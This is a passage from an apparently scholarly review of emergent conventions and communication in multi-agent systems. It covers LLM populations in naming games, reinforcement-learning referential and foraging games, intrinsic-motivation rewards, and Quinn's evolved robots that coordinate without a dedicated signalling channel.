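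Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". For each pair, Llama populations almost always settled on the same word, whereas GPT-4o populations of this size showed only mild biases. Phi-4 populations behaved most like a minimal naming game whose agents have a fixed preference for one word, though they differed strongly from that game on five of the eleven pairs.

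### Why chance matters less in a large population

When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and then 100 per cent over four increasing population sizes. The agents' table was the same at every size, so only the number of agents can explain the change.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose A wins whenever at least 48 per cent of agents choose it at the start, and B wins otherwise. The threshold is below 50 per cent because of how agents respond to mixed records. Each agent's first choice is random, with equal chances of A and B. Among 24 agents, A's starting share typically differs from 50 per cent by about 10 points, so A loses 42 per cent of runs. With 1,000 agents the typical difference is 1.6 points and A loses 10 per cent of runs. With 10,000 it is half a point, and A loses about three runs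 in 100,000.

In the real simulations, chance also acts after the first choices, but its influence shrinks with population size in a similar way. A small population can settle on whichever word gets an early lead, so its outcome partly reflects what agents prefer at the start. A large population stays mixed for longer, which gives the agents' responses to their records time to become the main influence. This is how a group can reverse its members' initial preference only above a certain size.

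| Model | Words | Effect of population size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | short, tall | The same word always wins, even with two agents |
| Llama 3.1 | straight, gay | Single agents favour "straight", groups of six or more favour "gay" |
| QwQ-32B | Black, White | Either word can win until there are about 10,000 agents |
| Llama 3.1 | old, young; less, more | Large populations fail to agree |

Flint and colleagues also wrote equations for an infinitely large population and calculated whether agreement on each word would survive a small disturbance. They found that agreement on either word would survive in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. In those cases, a population that already used the losing word could keep it, but a large population starting with empty records never comes to agree on it. In most of the other combinations, a small disturbance would end agreement on the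 losing word.

For anyone testing such systems, a trial with one agent or with 24 may give the wrong forecast for 10,000.

### Agreement without points

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the points from the naming game. In each episode, a speaker labels an object known only as "ref_07" with one of three meaningless strings, such as "vokhg". The listener adds that string to its memory, which holds the last ten labels it has heard. The agents' memories do not record whether their own labels matched. Populations of 24 GPT-4o agents still came to share a label, and each of the three labels won in some runs.

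Tanaka explains this with a model in which every agent has a probability of saying each label. The speaker draws one label, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × (1 for the label heard, 0 for the others)

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, every agent is equally likely to say either, and α is 0.2. If a speaker happens to say A, the listener's probability of saying A rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The listener is now more likely to say A to other agents, so a preference for A that began by chance can spread. This happens only because a speaker has to pick one label. If speakers could transmit their actual probabilities, a listener at 50–50 would receive 50–50 and stay unchanged.

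When speakers send *m* labels at a time, the accidents partly cancel out. The number of episodes needed for agreement grows roughly as

*m* × N² / α²

At α = 1 the listener copies the last word it heard. This is the same as the game in which agents always say their newest word, and it has the same N² growth. Tanaka calls the process memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene can spread through a population by chance.

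Even a slight preference changes the outcome if it acts in every episode. Let *h* measure how far speakers lean towards A. Starting from even shares, the probability that A wins is about

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*N*h*/α))

With *m* = 1, α = 0.2 and *h* = 0.01, a speaker who would have said A 50 per cent of the time says it 50.25 per cent of the time. A wins about 60 per cent of runs with 8 agents, 77 per cent with 24, and over 99 per cent with 100. In Tanaka's experiments, GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winning word varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

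Tests of the N² rule used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 in groups of 2 to 32, with five runs for each model and group size. Early progress towards agreement and the time to reach it followed the predictions fairly closely. But runs lasted only 30 episodes per agent, and the timing results excluded runs that had not reached agreement by then. Larger groups need more episodes per agent, so excluding these runs probably made larger groups look faster than they are.

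The rule also differs from what Flint and colleagues saw. In their large populations, the number of rounds to consensus levelled off as N grew, whereas under pure drift it would keep rising. The number of episodes therefore grew only in proportion to N. The likely reason is that those agents amplify chance majorities. According to *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), language models tend to assert whichever word has the majority in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly. If an agent that has heard A six times out of ten says A eight times out of ten, A's lead grows without any luck.

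Tanaka's result shows that these models can reach agreement without a stated payoff, but not that they would agree without being told to do anything. The prompt tells each agent that both players are labelling the same thing, and the only clue it gives is what others have called it. For a model trained to continue text and follow instructions, this may well work as a request to repeat a label. Tanaka kept this wording in every run, so its effect is unknown. The program also requires a valid label from every speaker, so the drive to communicate in this game comes from that requirement and from whatever makes a model reuse the labels in front of it.

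### Longer memories and fixed neighbours

In real systems, agents rarely all meet one another. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* covers 432 runs of 1,600 episodes each, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight networks of 16 agents. Each agent had three neighbours and remembered its last 2, 5 or 10 episodes. The agents chose from ten letters and earned points for matching. In four of the networks, any two agents were only a few links apart, and the other four had tighter clusters or longer paths.

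| Network | Episodes remembered | Matches at the end | Episodes until the number of letters settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Short paths | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory made populations settle more slowly in the first kind of network and faster in the second. The populations that settled faster, however, did so on several letters rather than one. Clusters quickly agreed internally, and their members had little reason to change because their long memories were full of local matches. In both kinds of network, agents with longer memories kept more letters in use.

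The agents' choices were easier to predict from their partners' recent choices than from which letters had earned them points. This fits Tanaka's finding that agents can agree without being given points, although copying one's partners is also a sensible way to earn them.

For larger networks, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* reuses the tables that Flint and colleagues made. The simulations had 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Some populations were fully mixed, in others every agent had four fixed neighbours, and in others some agents had more links than the rest. Excluding the two Llama word pairs that had failed to reach consensus, all 42 combinations of model and word pair reached it on every network. In 40 of them, the same word won most runs on every network.

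Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. The winning word was predictable in large populations, but it depended on which agents could interact. When any two agents could interact, "she" always beat "he" in populations of 10,000 or more. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 95 per cent of runs with 10,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The winner between "tall" and "short" also switched between the two arrangements.

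Fixed neighbours usually slowed agreement, by a factor of up to twelve. But Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" always agreed when each had four fixed neighbours, though they never did in large mixed populations. When the simulation reshuffled the neighbours before each episode, the agents again failed to agree, so they evidently needed to meet the same partners repeatedly.

### How one model's randomness affects the group

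In De Nobili and colleagues' game, a language model decides whether the hearer recognises a word. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They tested three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 14B, in populations of 50 to 150.

Their condition for a lead to grow is that 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive, where π is the chance of recognising a known word and φ is the chance of wrongly accepting an unknown one. This condition explains much of what happened.

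- Mistral had π near 1 and φ near 0 at almost any temperature, which gives a value of about 2, the maximum. Temperature made no measurable difference to how long its populations took.
- Llama's π fell to about 0.55 at the highest temperature, and its φ began near 0.5. This gives 1.65 − 1 − 1 = −0.35, so leads at first tended to shrink. As φ declined during the run, the population could agree after all, but it took about four times as long as at the lowest temperature.
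- Phi-3 agreed faster at high temperatures even though its π was lower. At the highest temperature its agents held fewer than four words each on average, so they avoided the long lists that had kept them from agreeing at the lowest.

The Phi-3 results show the limits of the theory, which considers only two competing words and so misses the effect of long lists. Still, a designer could measure π and φ in advance to get some idea of how a group will behave. The prompts here contain no points either, but the program adds and deletes words itself, so the experiment is little evidence of whether the models would do this unprompted.

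### Where the studies agree

Agents built from the same model usually reach consensus in a mixed population, and chance has less effect on which word wins as the population grows. Flint's tables and Tanaka's live agents independently support the second point, using different prompts and mathematics. In both, a preference too small to notice in one agent can determine which word thousands of agents adopt.

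*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports two models whose populations formed no convention. The other models reached one 2 to 28 times faster than the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 episodes. *Who Is the Influencer?*, which covers seven model families, reports that in populations combining different models, the stronger model's word took over.

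Most of the detailed evidence comes from models that were old by late 2026. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash all date from 2024 or early 2025, and the newest model in these experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, is from October 2025. The thresholds vary so much between models and word pairs that none of them can be assumed to apply to a current model. The effect of population size is more likely to hold, because it depends on random variations averaging out in large groups.

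### Are these outcomes norms?

If the winning word is certain in advance, it is less clear that the population chose it. Anagnou and Salge argued in November 2026 that some of Flint's results are not norms. By their definition, a norm must be a shared habit that the agents sustain by affecting one another's stakes, and similar groups must be able to end up with different habits.

Anagnou and Salge's example of such a norm is sharecropping in India. Nearly everyone in a village divides the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differ between villages with similar soil and rainfall. Animals that all drink from the only water hole have no such norm, because the landscape explains their behaviour. High-speed trading firms have no norm of speed either. Each firm's speed affects its rivals' profits, but the firms in every such market race towards the fastest connection available. Anagnou and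 Salge call this social scaffolding.

By this standard, QwQ's agreement on "Black" or "White" can be a norm among 1,000 agents, since either word may win. Above about 10,000 agents, it becomes social scaffolding. Llama's agreement on "short" or "tall" is never a norm, even between two agents. Adding members can turn a norm into something else even though each member follows the same table. Anagnou and Salge accept this odd result because they want to identify behaviour that depends on a group's history, and history no longer makes a difference in the larger population.

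It is also uncertain whether the agents keep agreeing because they influence one another's points. Anagnou and Salge's test is to remove that influence and see whether the behaviour disappears. Flint and colleagues did not try this, but Tanaka tried something close to it, and GPT-4o agents still agreed. Agreement among GPT-4o agents may therefore not depend on points, but the two games differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

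One could reply in defense of the word "convention" that Lewis required only that another habit would have worked as well, even if the group had no real chance of adopting it. If every country had come to drive on the right because most people are right-handed, driving on the left would still have worked, so keeping right would still be a convention.

GPT-4o fits this reply well. Both words were stable in all eleven of its pairs, and when mixed populations of 10,000 started on the losing word, the median committed minority needed to dislodge that word was about 10 per cent. Anagnou and Salge explicitly exclude such cases, because they don't count an alternative that would be stable but is never reached. But they are defining norms, and the agreement may be a convention without being a norm, so both sides can be right.

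The defender can also question what counts as a similar group. QwQ populations choose "her" and GPT-4o populations choose "his" in the same game for the same points. If groups running different models count as similar, then similar groups do end up with different habits, whatever their size. Anagnou and Salge could answer that the difference comes from each model's training, not from anything that happened in the group. That seems right, and it means we learn more from the result about the model than about the population.

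Llama's choice of word is as arbitrary in Lewis's sense as the choice between Q and M, but for most of its pairs, Llama agents could not keep using the losing word even if they all started with it. In the network simulations, 10,000 agents who all began with "short" switched to "tall" without any committed agents, even though "short" was stable according to Flint's equations.

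## Agents that learn to communicate for a reward

The points in Ashery and colleagues' prompts did not change the language models themselves. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and a reward changes the agent by making the rewarded behavior more likely. A designer can therefore use the reward, rather than the script, to give agents a reason to communicate. The script still picks the agents and makes the speaker send a symbol, but the speaker may send the same one every time, and the hearer may ignore it. The agents communicate only if they learn that doing so increases their reward, and in some experiments they never did.

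### One round of a referential game

Much of this research uses the referential game, a version of Lewis's signalling game for neural networks. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, defines a round in four steps:

1. The sender sees a target object.
2. The sender produces a message.
3. The receiver gets the message and a set of candidates in random order, one of which is the target.
4. The receiver picks a candidate, and the round succeeds if this is the target.

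With ten candidates, a receiver that ignores the message is right one time in ten.

The guessing game of the Talking Heads went much the same way, but Steels himself wrote the rule by which his agents changed their scores. A neural network learns by a general procedure that nudges its internal numbers in whatever direction makes a rewarded choice more likely. Toquebiau and colleagues train their speakers like this, from successes only. In the simplest case, an agent has a single topic and a score for each word, and it says each word with a probability proportional to e^score. After a success, the scores change as follows:

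word used: score rises by η × (1 − its probability)

every other word: score falls by η × its own probability

Here η sets the step size. Suppose a speaker has two words, "wa" and "mo", both with a score of 0, so it says each half the time. If η is 1 and "wa" succeeds, the score of "wa" rises to 0.5 and that of "mo" falls to −0.5. The speaker now says "wa" 73 per cent of the time, and a second success raises this to 82 per cent.

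When the procedure raises the probability of "wa", the score of "mo" falls because the two probabilities must add up to 1. The agents therefore get lateral inhibition without a separate rule for it. However, a real network has no separate scores for each topic. The same internal numbers determine which words it produces for every object, so a success with one face also changes the words it uses for similar faces.

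The first successes are luck, because the messages don't yet mean anything and the receiver is guessing. When a guess is right, the reward strengthens both the sender's choice of word and the receiver's reading of it. But if the receiver learns early to ignore messages, the agents can get stuck in a pooling equilibrium, as evolving populations can.

### Free channels that went unused

Conflicting interests make this outcome more likely. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had two agents divide up a set of items. Each agent valued the items differently and could not see the other's values. The agents could make proposals and could also send, without penalty, symbols that had no set meaning. Agents rewarded only for the value of their own share learned to bargain through proposals but made no effective use of the symbols, while agents rewarded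 for the value of both shares learned to use them. The selfish agents may have lost little by this, since an agent that reveals how badly it wants an item invites a worse offer.

Agents with identical interests can also fail to start communicating. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues addressed this in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by adding two terms to the objective the agents learn to maximise. One favours speakers whose messages depend on what they have seen, and the other favours listeners whose actions depend on the message. A speaker can therefore learn to be informative before anyone understands it, and a listener can learn to pay attention before there is much to understand. The extra terms helped agents to communicate in tasks where the shared reward was often not enough. They also build part of the drive to communicate back into the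 agents, because the agents now get credit for signalling and listening in themselves.

### Success without a shared language

In a naming game, every agent both speaks and listens, learns only from its own exchanges and meets many partners. For years, most experiments with neural networks lacked at least one of these features. In *Emergent communication at scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) objected that the field relied mostly on games with one speaker and one listener. According to *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the agents were also often under central control, which becomes a problem when they have to communicate with agents outside that control.

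Some recent work still trains agents with information they could not get from one another. Kim's agents send drawings, and during training the receiver's error passes back through the drawing into the sender's network, which shows the sender how to move each line. A speaker in a naming game, by contrast, learns at most which object the hearer chose.

Training agents with more partners doesn't by itself produce a common language. *Revisiting populations in multiagent communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) showed that the usual training gives a whole population the same objective as a single pair, because receivers adapt to whichever senders they train with. When the team limited this adaptation, agents could communicate with partners they had never met.

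In November 2026, Toquebiau and colleagues measured the effect of having agents both speak and listen. They compared their usual agents, which do both and imitate the words they hear, with agents that did not imitate, and with populations in which half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. The table shows the results for ten agents after two million games with sets of three colours or ten celebrity faces. "Same word" is the chance that two agents use the same word for the same topic in the same scene.

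| Agents | Colours: success | Colours: same word | Faces: success | Faces: same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles, with imitation | 99.1% | 93.2% | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Both roles, no imitation | 99.5% | 76.5% | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Fixed roles | 97.4% | 5.8% | 88.5% | 13.8% |

Agents with fixed roles communicated well but had almost no words in common. A speaker that never listens has no need to know what other speakers say, and the listeners learned every speaker's language. They could do this because the agents had 100 symbols to choose from and different speakers used different ones. The lower success rate doesn't explain this difference. When the team trained both kinds of population on faces until 95 per cent of games succeeded, agents with both roles used the same word 74 per cent of the time, and those with fixed roles 16 per cent. Agents with fixed roles also needed about 20 million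 games to reach that success rate, compared with 500,000 for agents with both roles.

The agents are rewarded for being understood, so a shared vocabulary has to come from something else. Here it comes mostly from agents exchanging roles, and partly from the imitation that the designers added. Imitation slightly lowered success on both sets, but it made the language easier to learn. In another test with colours, a newcomer needed about 10,000 games to understand a population trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 to understand one trained with imitation at full weight.

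Toquebiau and colleagues tested the effect of population size by training populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on photographs of everyday scenes, with an average of 100,000 games per agent in each population. Success fell slightly as the population grew, from 99.0 to 97.4 and 95.9 per cent, while the chance of agents using the same word stayed at 91 to 92 per cent. In the minimal naming game, an agent in a population 100 times larger has to play ten times as many games. The neural agents probably avoid this increase because their set of symbols is fixed, so extra agents don't add words that the population must then discard.

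### Finding food together

In a referential game, communication is the whole task, so agents are in effect rewarded for communicating. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead gives agents a task in which communication is only a means to an end. Two agents move around a five-by-five grid, and each sees only its own cell and those next to it. The grid contains two items with different scores, and each agent learns the score of only one. To succeed, both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. They can't see each other, but at every step each sends one of four symbols to the other.

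If they succeed, both agents earn 1 point plus a bonus for speed:

bonus = (10 − steps taken) / 10

A success after six steps therefore earns each agent 1.4 points, and after a failure each agent loses 1 point. The reward does not depend on the messages they send. The agents learn to move and to send messages at the same time, each from its own experience, and they share no part of their networks.

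In the second task, agents have to pick up two items in the order they appeared. The items appear at different times during the first six steps, while the agents can't move. The agents can exchange messages only when they are in neighbouring cells, so by the time they can talk, they have to refer to something that happened earlier and elsewhere. Their performance began to level off after around a billion steps of training.

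Agents succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time in both tasks, including with scores they had not seen in training. Some of that success doesn't require communication. Scores go up to 250, so an agent that sees 222 can be fairly sure it has found the better item. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues therefore also tested agents on pairs of items that both scored between 160 and 240. Agents that could exchange messages succeeded 85 per cent of the time. Agents trained without messages succeeded 40 per cent of the time if they could not see each other and 60 per cent if they could, because a partner's movements also reveal some information.

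The messages carried the relevant information, because a simple statistical model could use an agent's sequence of symbols to predict an item's position and its score or time of appearance better than chance. This is weaker evidence than a naming game provides, since it doesn't identify any symbol as the word for a place or a time.

### An agent that doesn't understand itself

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also paired trained agents with exact copies of themselves. The table shows results for the first task. Similarity is 1 if two agents send identical sequences in the same situation, and agents choosing at random among four symbols would score at least about 0.25.

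| Training | Success with others | Success with a copy of itself | Similarity of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, only with each other | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents, also with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents, only with one another | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

The pair in the first row had developed two languages. For example, agent A might say "1" for a high score, which B has learned to understand, while B says "3" for the same thing, which A understands. Both earn their reward, but A can't understand a copy of itself because it has never heard anyone say "1" for a high score.

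Adding a third agent, C, changes this, because C has to understand both A and B, which is easier if they speak alike. Likewise, A has to understand both B and C, which pushes B and C to speak alike. Once all three speak alike, an agent that understands the others also understands its own messages. Letting agents play with copies of themselves has the same effect more directly.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues prove a version of this argument by assuming that an agent does worse with a new partner the more that partner's messages differ from those it already understands. The fixed-role listeners in Toquebiau's experiment did not fit this assumption, since they understood speakers who had few words in common. The assumption is more plausible for the foraging agents, whose four symbols leave little room for a separate vocabulary for each partner. Even so, their similarity of 0.53 shows that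 they did not fully converge on a single language.

Adding a third agent brought most of the benefit. In larger groups, the similarity of messages rose a little further and then levelled off, and training took longer. Messages also became more systematic as groups grew, meaning that similar situations led to more similar messages. This increase stopped at about six agents, or at 12 to 15 if agents also played with their own copies.

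When 15 agents were arranged in a ring and trained only with their two neighbours, those that also used self-play formed something like a chain of dialects, in which both similarity and success declined gradually with distance. Without self-play, an agent's messages could resemble those of an agent it had never met more than those of its own partner. This makes sense if agents come to speak alike because they share a listener. Agent 2 has to understand agents 1 and 3, which pushes those two to speak alike, but nothing pushes agent 2 to speak like either of them.

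### Strangers from another group

In June 2026, Kim tested whether agents could communicate with members of a group that had trained separately from theirs. The messages were drawings made of straight lines. Sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two handwritten sevens, so a drawing had to convey the kind rather than the particular picture. Kim trained 16 groups of each size until communication within them reached a set level, then paired senders from one group with receivers from another.

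| Pictures | Agents per group | Success within the group | Success with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 95% | 23% |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 95% | 90% |
| Small photographs | 1 | 60% | 16% |
| Small photographs | 64 | 60% | 46% |

A group of one is an agent that communicates only with itself. Guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

As groups grew, drawings became more alike across groups but more varied within each one. An agent with many partners can't rely on a private code with any one of them, so it does better to draw something anyone could recognise. Kim measured this by comparing the agents' drawings with sketches that a program had optimised only to look like the pictures. Drawings from larger groups were closer to these sketches, and agents whose drawings were closer did better with strangers. The drawings still looked highly abstract to humans.

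When many senders trained with a single receiver, or many receivers with a single sender, success with strangers rose much more slowly than when there were many of both, probably because the others all adapted to that one agent. The number of training rounds a group needed grew only in proportion to its size, although the number of possible pairs grows with the square of its size. This also suggests that the agents were not learning a separate code for each partner.

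The result should not carry over to words. Ten words can name ten things in 3,628,800 ways without ambiguity, all of which work equally well. If two isolated groups each settle on one of these at random, on average only one of the ten words will mean the same thing in both, however large the groups are. Strangers can understand drawings more often than this because a drawing can resemble what it stands for. Kim's agents understand strangers to the extent that their drawings are no longer arbitrary, and so are less like conventions in Lewis's sense.

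### Looking for the right level of difficulty

In all these experiments, somebody outside the group rewards the agents for finding the right object or item. In *The Autotelic Principle* (2004), Steels proposed a drive that needs no such reward. An autotelic activity is one that people pursue for its own sake. Steels took the idea from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who had studied people such as climbers and chess players and found that they were most absorbed when the challenge matched their skill. People become anxious when the challenge is too great and bored when it is too small.

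In Steels's version, an agent monitors its own performance and has settings that determine how hard its tasks are. It keeps the settings fixed while it learns, makes the tasks harder once it performs reliably, and makes them easier if it keeps failing. This gives it a reason to move on to harder games, whereas an agent that sought only success could keep playing the easiest one forever.

Cornudella, Van Eecke and van Trijp tested intrinsic motivation in a language game in *How Intrinsic Motivation can Speed Up Language Emergence* (2015). In earlier experiments, the researchers had usually decided when agents were ready for more complex communication. Here the agents judged their own skill at reaching their communicative goals and set themselves new challenges accordingly. They progressed through the stages on their own and moved from one to the next faster.

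This means the designer no longer has to supply the timetable, but still has to supply the games and a way to tell whether a game succeeded. The drive also isn't specific to communication. An agent driven to find a challenge that matches its skill could find one by stacking blocks alone.

### Wanting to be understood

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) looked for a drive aimed at other agents. They suggest that humans evolved a wish to understand others and be understood by them, even when they gain nothing else by it. As evidence, they cite deaf children who grow up without a sign language and invent one together, and infants who become very distressed when a parent's face suddenly goes blank. They acknowledge that the first example is hard to interpret because those children live among people who already use language.

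To test possible drives, they simulated a task called perceptual crossing, which psychologists had used with people. Two players move around a circle without seeing anything, and each feels a buzz on meeting one of three things:

- the other player, who then feels a buzz too;
- the other player's "shadow", which follows that player at a fixed distance and gives only the person who touches it a buzz;
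- a stationary object.

A single buzz feels the same in all three cases, so a player can recognise the other player only by how the buzzes respond to its own movements. Human pairs manage this, partly by taking turns to move, and spend most of their time with each other. Earlier researchers evolved simulated agents that did the same, but selected them for staying close to each other. Fernando and colleagues wanted a reward that would lead agents to each other without the program identifying what they had touched.

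They began with curiosity. Each agent has a small network that predicts whether it will feel a buzz at the next step, with a confidence of *p*. The agent's reward is

1 − *p* if the prediction is right, and *p*^*n* if it is wrong

If *n* is 2, for example, an agent that was 90 per cent sure earns 0.81 for being wrong and only 0.1 for being right. The reward therefore encourages agents to seek situations where they expect to know what will happen but can still be surprised. Surprise was not enough to draw agents together in the simulations, although another agent should be an ideal source of it and some researchers had suggested it would be enough. The agents briefly preferred each other early in training, but not overall. Their predictions always had some weakness, which an agent could exploit just as well by moving back and forth across a stationary object.

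The other rewards were for being understood, in three different senses.

**Imitation.** An agent earns a reward if it produces a pattern of buzzes by moving and then feels the same pattern while standing still. It also earns a reward if it feels a pattern while standing still and then reproduces it by moving. To check for a match, the program compares the first five steps of the agent's recent history with the next five.

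The influence reward uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, so it doesn't require an exact copy. An agent gets more reward when the buzzes it causes reveal more about those it feels afterwards (influence), and when the buzzes it feels reveal more about those it causes afterwards (being influenced). Only recent increases count, so an agent eventually stops being rewarded for an old routine.

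**Anticipation.** The reward is the same as for influence, but each agent's actions are now delayed by two steps. An agent that only reacts will always be late, so it has to predict what the other agent will do.

With each of these rewards, the agents met each other far more often than they met the shadows or the stationary objects, averaged over five runs. A stationary object can't imitate anyone or respond to what an agent does, so an agent earns little reward from meeting one. Imitation led to rigid, repetitive exchanges, and influence led to more varied ones. Under the delay, the agents moved around the circle together, though one of them would sometimes stop and catch up later.

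When Fernando and colleagues removed the reward for being influenced, the agents still met just as often, because they took turns influencing each other and had to be close to do so. The reward for being influenced mattered more in another test, where only the first agent knew which half of the circle the second should be in, and only the first earned anything when the second went there. The second agent did not cooperate unless the agents were also rewarded for influencing and being influenced. Those rewards let the first agent steer the second, because the first agent's behaviour had become rewarding to the second. This worked less well when both agents sought only to influence.

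In the negotiation experiment, agents with no shared interest left the free channel unused. Here the designers gave the two agents a shared interest in interaction itself, which one of them could then use to get something else done. But the drive is less general than its name suggests. Fernando and colleagues chose by hand which events count towards the mutual information, and the agents can already tell the buzzes they cause from those their partner causes. Each agent also learns to interact with one particular partner and would probably do less well with a stranger.

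The agents develop no names for objects. Each agent's stationary object is private, and Fernando and colleagues deliberately left out a shared one, so the circle contains nothing that both agents could attend to. The researchers compare the agents' exchanges to those between a young infant and a parent, which come before pointing and words. They think a much stricter test would be whether such a drive could lead agents to invent signs for other things in the world.

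## Communication that evolves among agents not built to communicate

Fernando and colleagues rewarded their agents for being understood instead of for completing a task, but the designers still had to put that reward there. In a naming game they supply far more, and several researchers have argued that it therefore cannot be an account of how communication began. Their objection has two premises and a conclusion:

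1. A naming game fixes who speaks and who listens, gives them a channel, and makes both take part.
2. Explaining how communication began includes explaining where the roles, the channel and the willingness to use them came from.
3. A naming game therefore cannot explain how communication began, however well it explains how a population comes to share words.

Nolfi, in *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents*, points out that the Talking Heads' behaviour is largely fixed, apart from what they communicate, so such models cannot show how language games themselves might have originated. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer also complain that naming games rarely address why agents communicate.

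Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, argue that nearly all existing models fix in advance at least one of the channel, the roles, and the forms that signals and responses can take. Hutchins and Johnson (2009), in *Modeling the Emergence of Language as an Embodied Collective Cognitive Activity*, reviewed two decades of work and found models in which structure emerged in a symbolic medium, but none in which the capacity for symbols itself emerged.

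It is less obvious that an explanation has to cover all this, since every explanation takes something as given. The argument that it must is that a signal and a response are useless without each other, a problem Cambier and colleagues describe. Biologists answer that either the signal or the response already existed for another reason. Arranz, Noble and Silverman (2011) explain in *The origins of communication revisited* that an animal has to bare its teeth before it can bite. Rivals that back off at the sight of teeth avoid the bite, and once rivals back off, baring its teeth benefits the animal even if it doesn't bite.

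Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, pointed out that in a model with a dedicated channel, a signal has no use except as a signal, and the sensor that picks it up detects nothing else. Neither can have been useful before communication existed, so the model cannot explain why either was there.

Another problem is explaining why agents would be willing to communicate. Dessalles argues in *Language* that people's eagerness to inform others looks like a losing strategy in Darwinian terms, because it seems to help the listener more than the speaker.

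### Robots that can only move

Quinn simulated small round robots with two wheels and eight sensors that detected objects up to about 5 centimetres away. Each pair started within sensor range and had ten seconds to move 25 centimetres without colliding or moving out of range of each other. The robots had no light or sound to signal with. They also could not tell which way a partner was facing, because a round robot looks the same from every side.

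A robot that simply drove off would lose its partner, so one had to lead and the other follow. The program did not assign these roles. Neural networks controlled the robots, and these started out random and evolved for 2,000 generations in a population of 180. Quinn tested each robot in 90 trials with different partners and always gave both partners the same score. In 27 of 30 runs, the robots evolved to do the task almost perfectly.

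In the run that Quinn analysed in detail, two robots usually settled their roles like this:

1. Both rotate anticlockwise until they almost face each other.
2. The robot that gets there first moves up close to its partner and shuffles back and forth.
3. When the partner has turned far enough, it reverses away.
4. The robot that was shuffling follows it.

The shuffling works as a signal that the other robot should lead. Nolfi mentions "after you" as a suggested English translation. Quinn traced the effect through the evolved network, which used only two of the eight sensors. If the sensor near the left wheel registers something very close for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses. If a front sensor detects the partner before this happens, the robot moves forward and starts to shuffle.

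How this behaviour evolved matters more for the objection. By about generation 20, the robots drove in straight lines, which earned some points but soon separated the pair. Between generations 50 and 100, they evolved ways to avoid collisions. As a side effect, two robots that met head-on got stuck, each repeatedly moving forward and backing off. Around generation 110, some robots began to back away when a partner stayed close long enough. The partner, no longer blocked, drove forward and so followed.

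At this stage there were two types of robot, one that backed away and one that did not, and only a mixed pair could escape. Both types persisted until about generation 370. Later robots could take either role, and had evolved behaviours that made them more likely to trigger the reversal in a partner. The movements that became the signal and response had thus started as ways of covering ground and avoiding collisions.

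### Is that communication or only coordination?

Arranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with different sensors and with if-then rules instead of neural networks. Very similar behaviour evolved, so Quinn's result does not depend on the details of his robots. But Arranz and colleagues doubted that the behaviour was communication.

They compare two ways of picking up a friend by car. In one, the driver circles the block until the friend sees the car go past and comes outside. Each relies on what the other does, but the driver would circle anyway. In the other, the driver honks three times, and the friend hears it and comes out. Only the honking is a signal, because it exists to inform the friend. Arranz and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that the shuffling had become exaggerated over the generations, as would be expected if evolution had shaped it to be noticed.

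To encourage this, they added noise to the sensors and gave some agents one or two bits of memory, running each of 18 combinations 30 times. In a few runs with memory, the agents came to take two steps forward and two back instead of one each way. But this was not a general trend, and those runs were not among the most successful. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was "at best a borderline case" of signalling. The agents had little to communicate about, because they always started close together and faced the same task.

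Exaggeration may be too strict a test. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* follows Scott-Phillips in defining a signal as an act that affects others, evolved because of that effect, and works because the response evolved too. The run that Quinn analysed seems to meet this definition, since the reversal evolved as a response to a partner's closeness and robots later evolved to trigger it. In the replication, the agents found a way to coordinate and then hardly changed it, so there is no evidence that the movement evolved because of its effect.

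Arranz and colleagues suggest using tasks in which agents must communicate about distant objects. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* describes an experiment with simulated robots that can tell others where food is, but those robots again have a dedicated communication system.

### Two routes from a blank start

Quinn showed that a behaviour can become a signal, but not under what conditions it will. Blythe and Scott-Phillips tested this with agents on a grid that contains food. Every agent has a light, and four inherited numbers determine what it does:

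- mobility is the chance that it moves at each step;
- directionality is how reliably it moves towards the nearest light, as opposed to in a random direction;
- brightness is how likely it is to use its light;
- contrast is how reliably the light depends on the presence of food.

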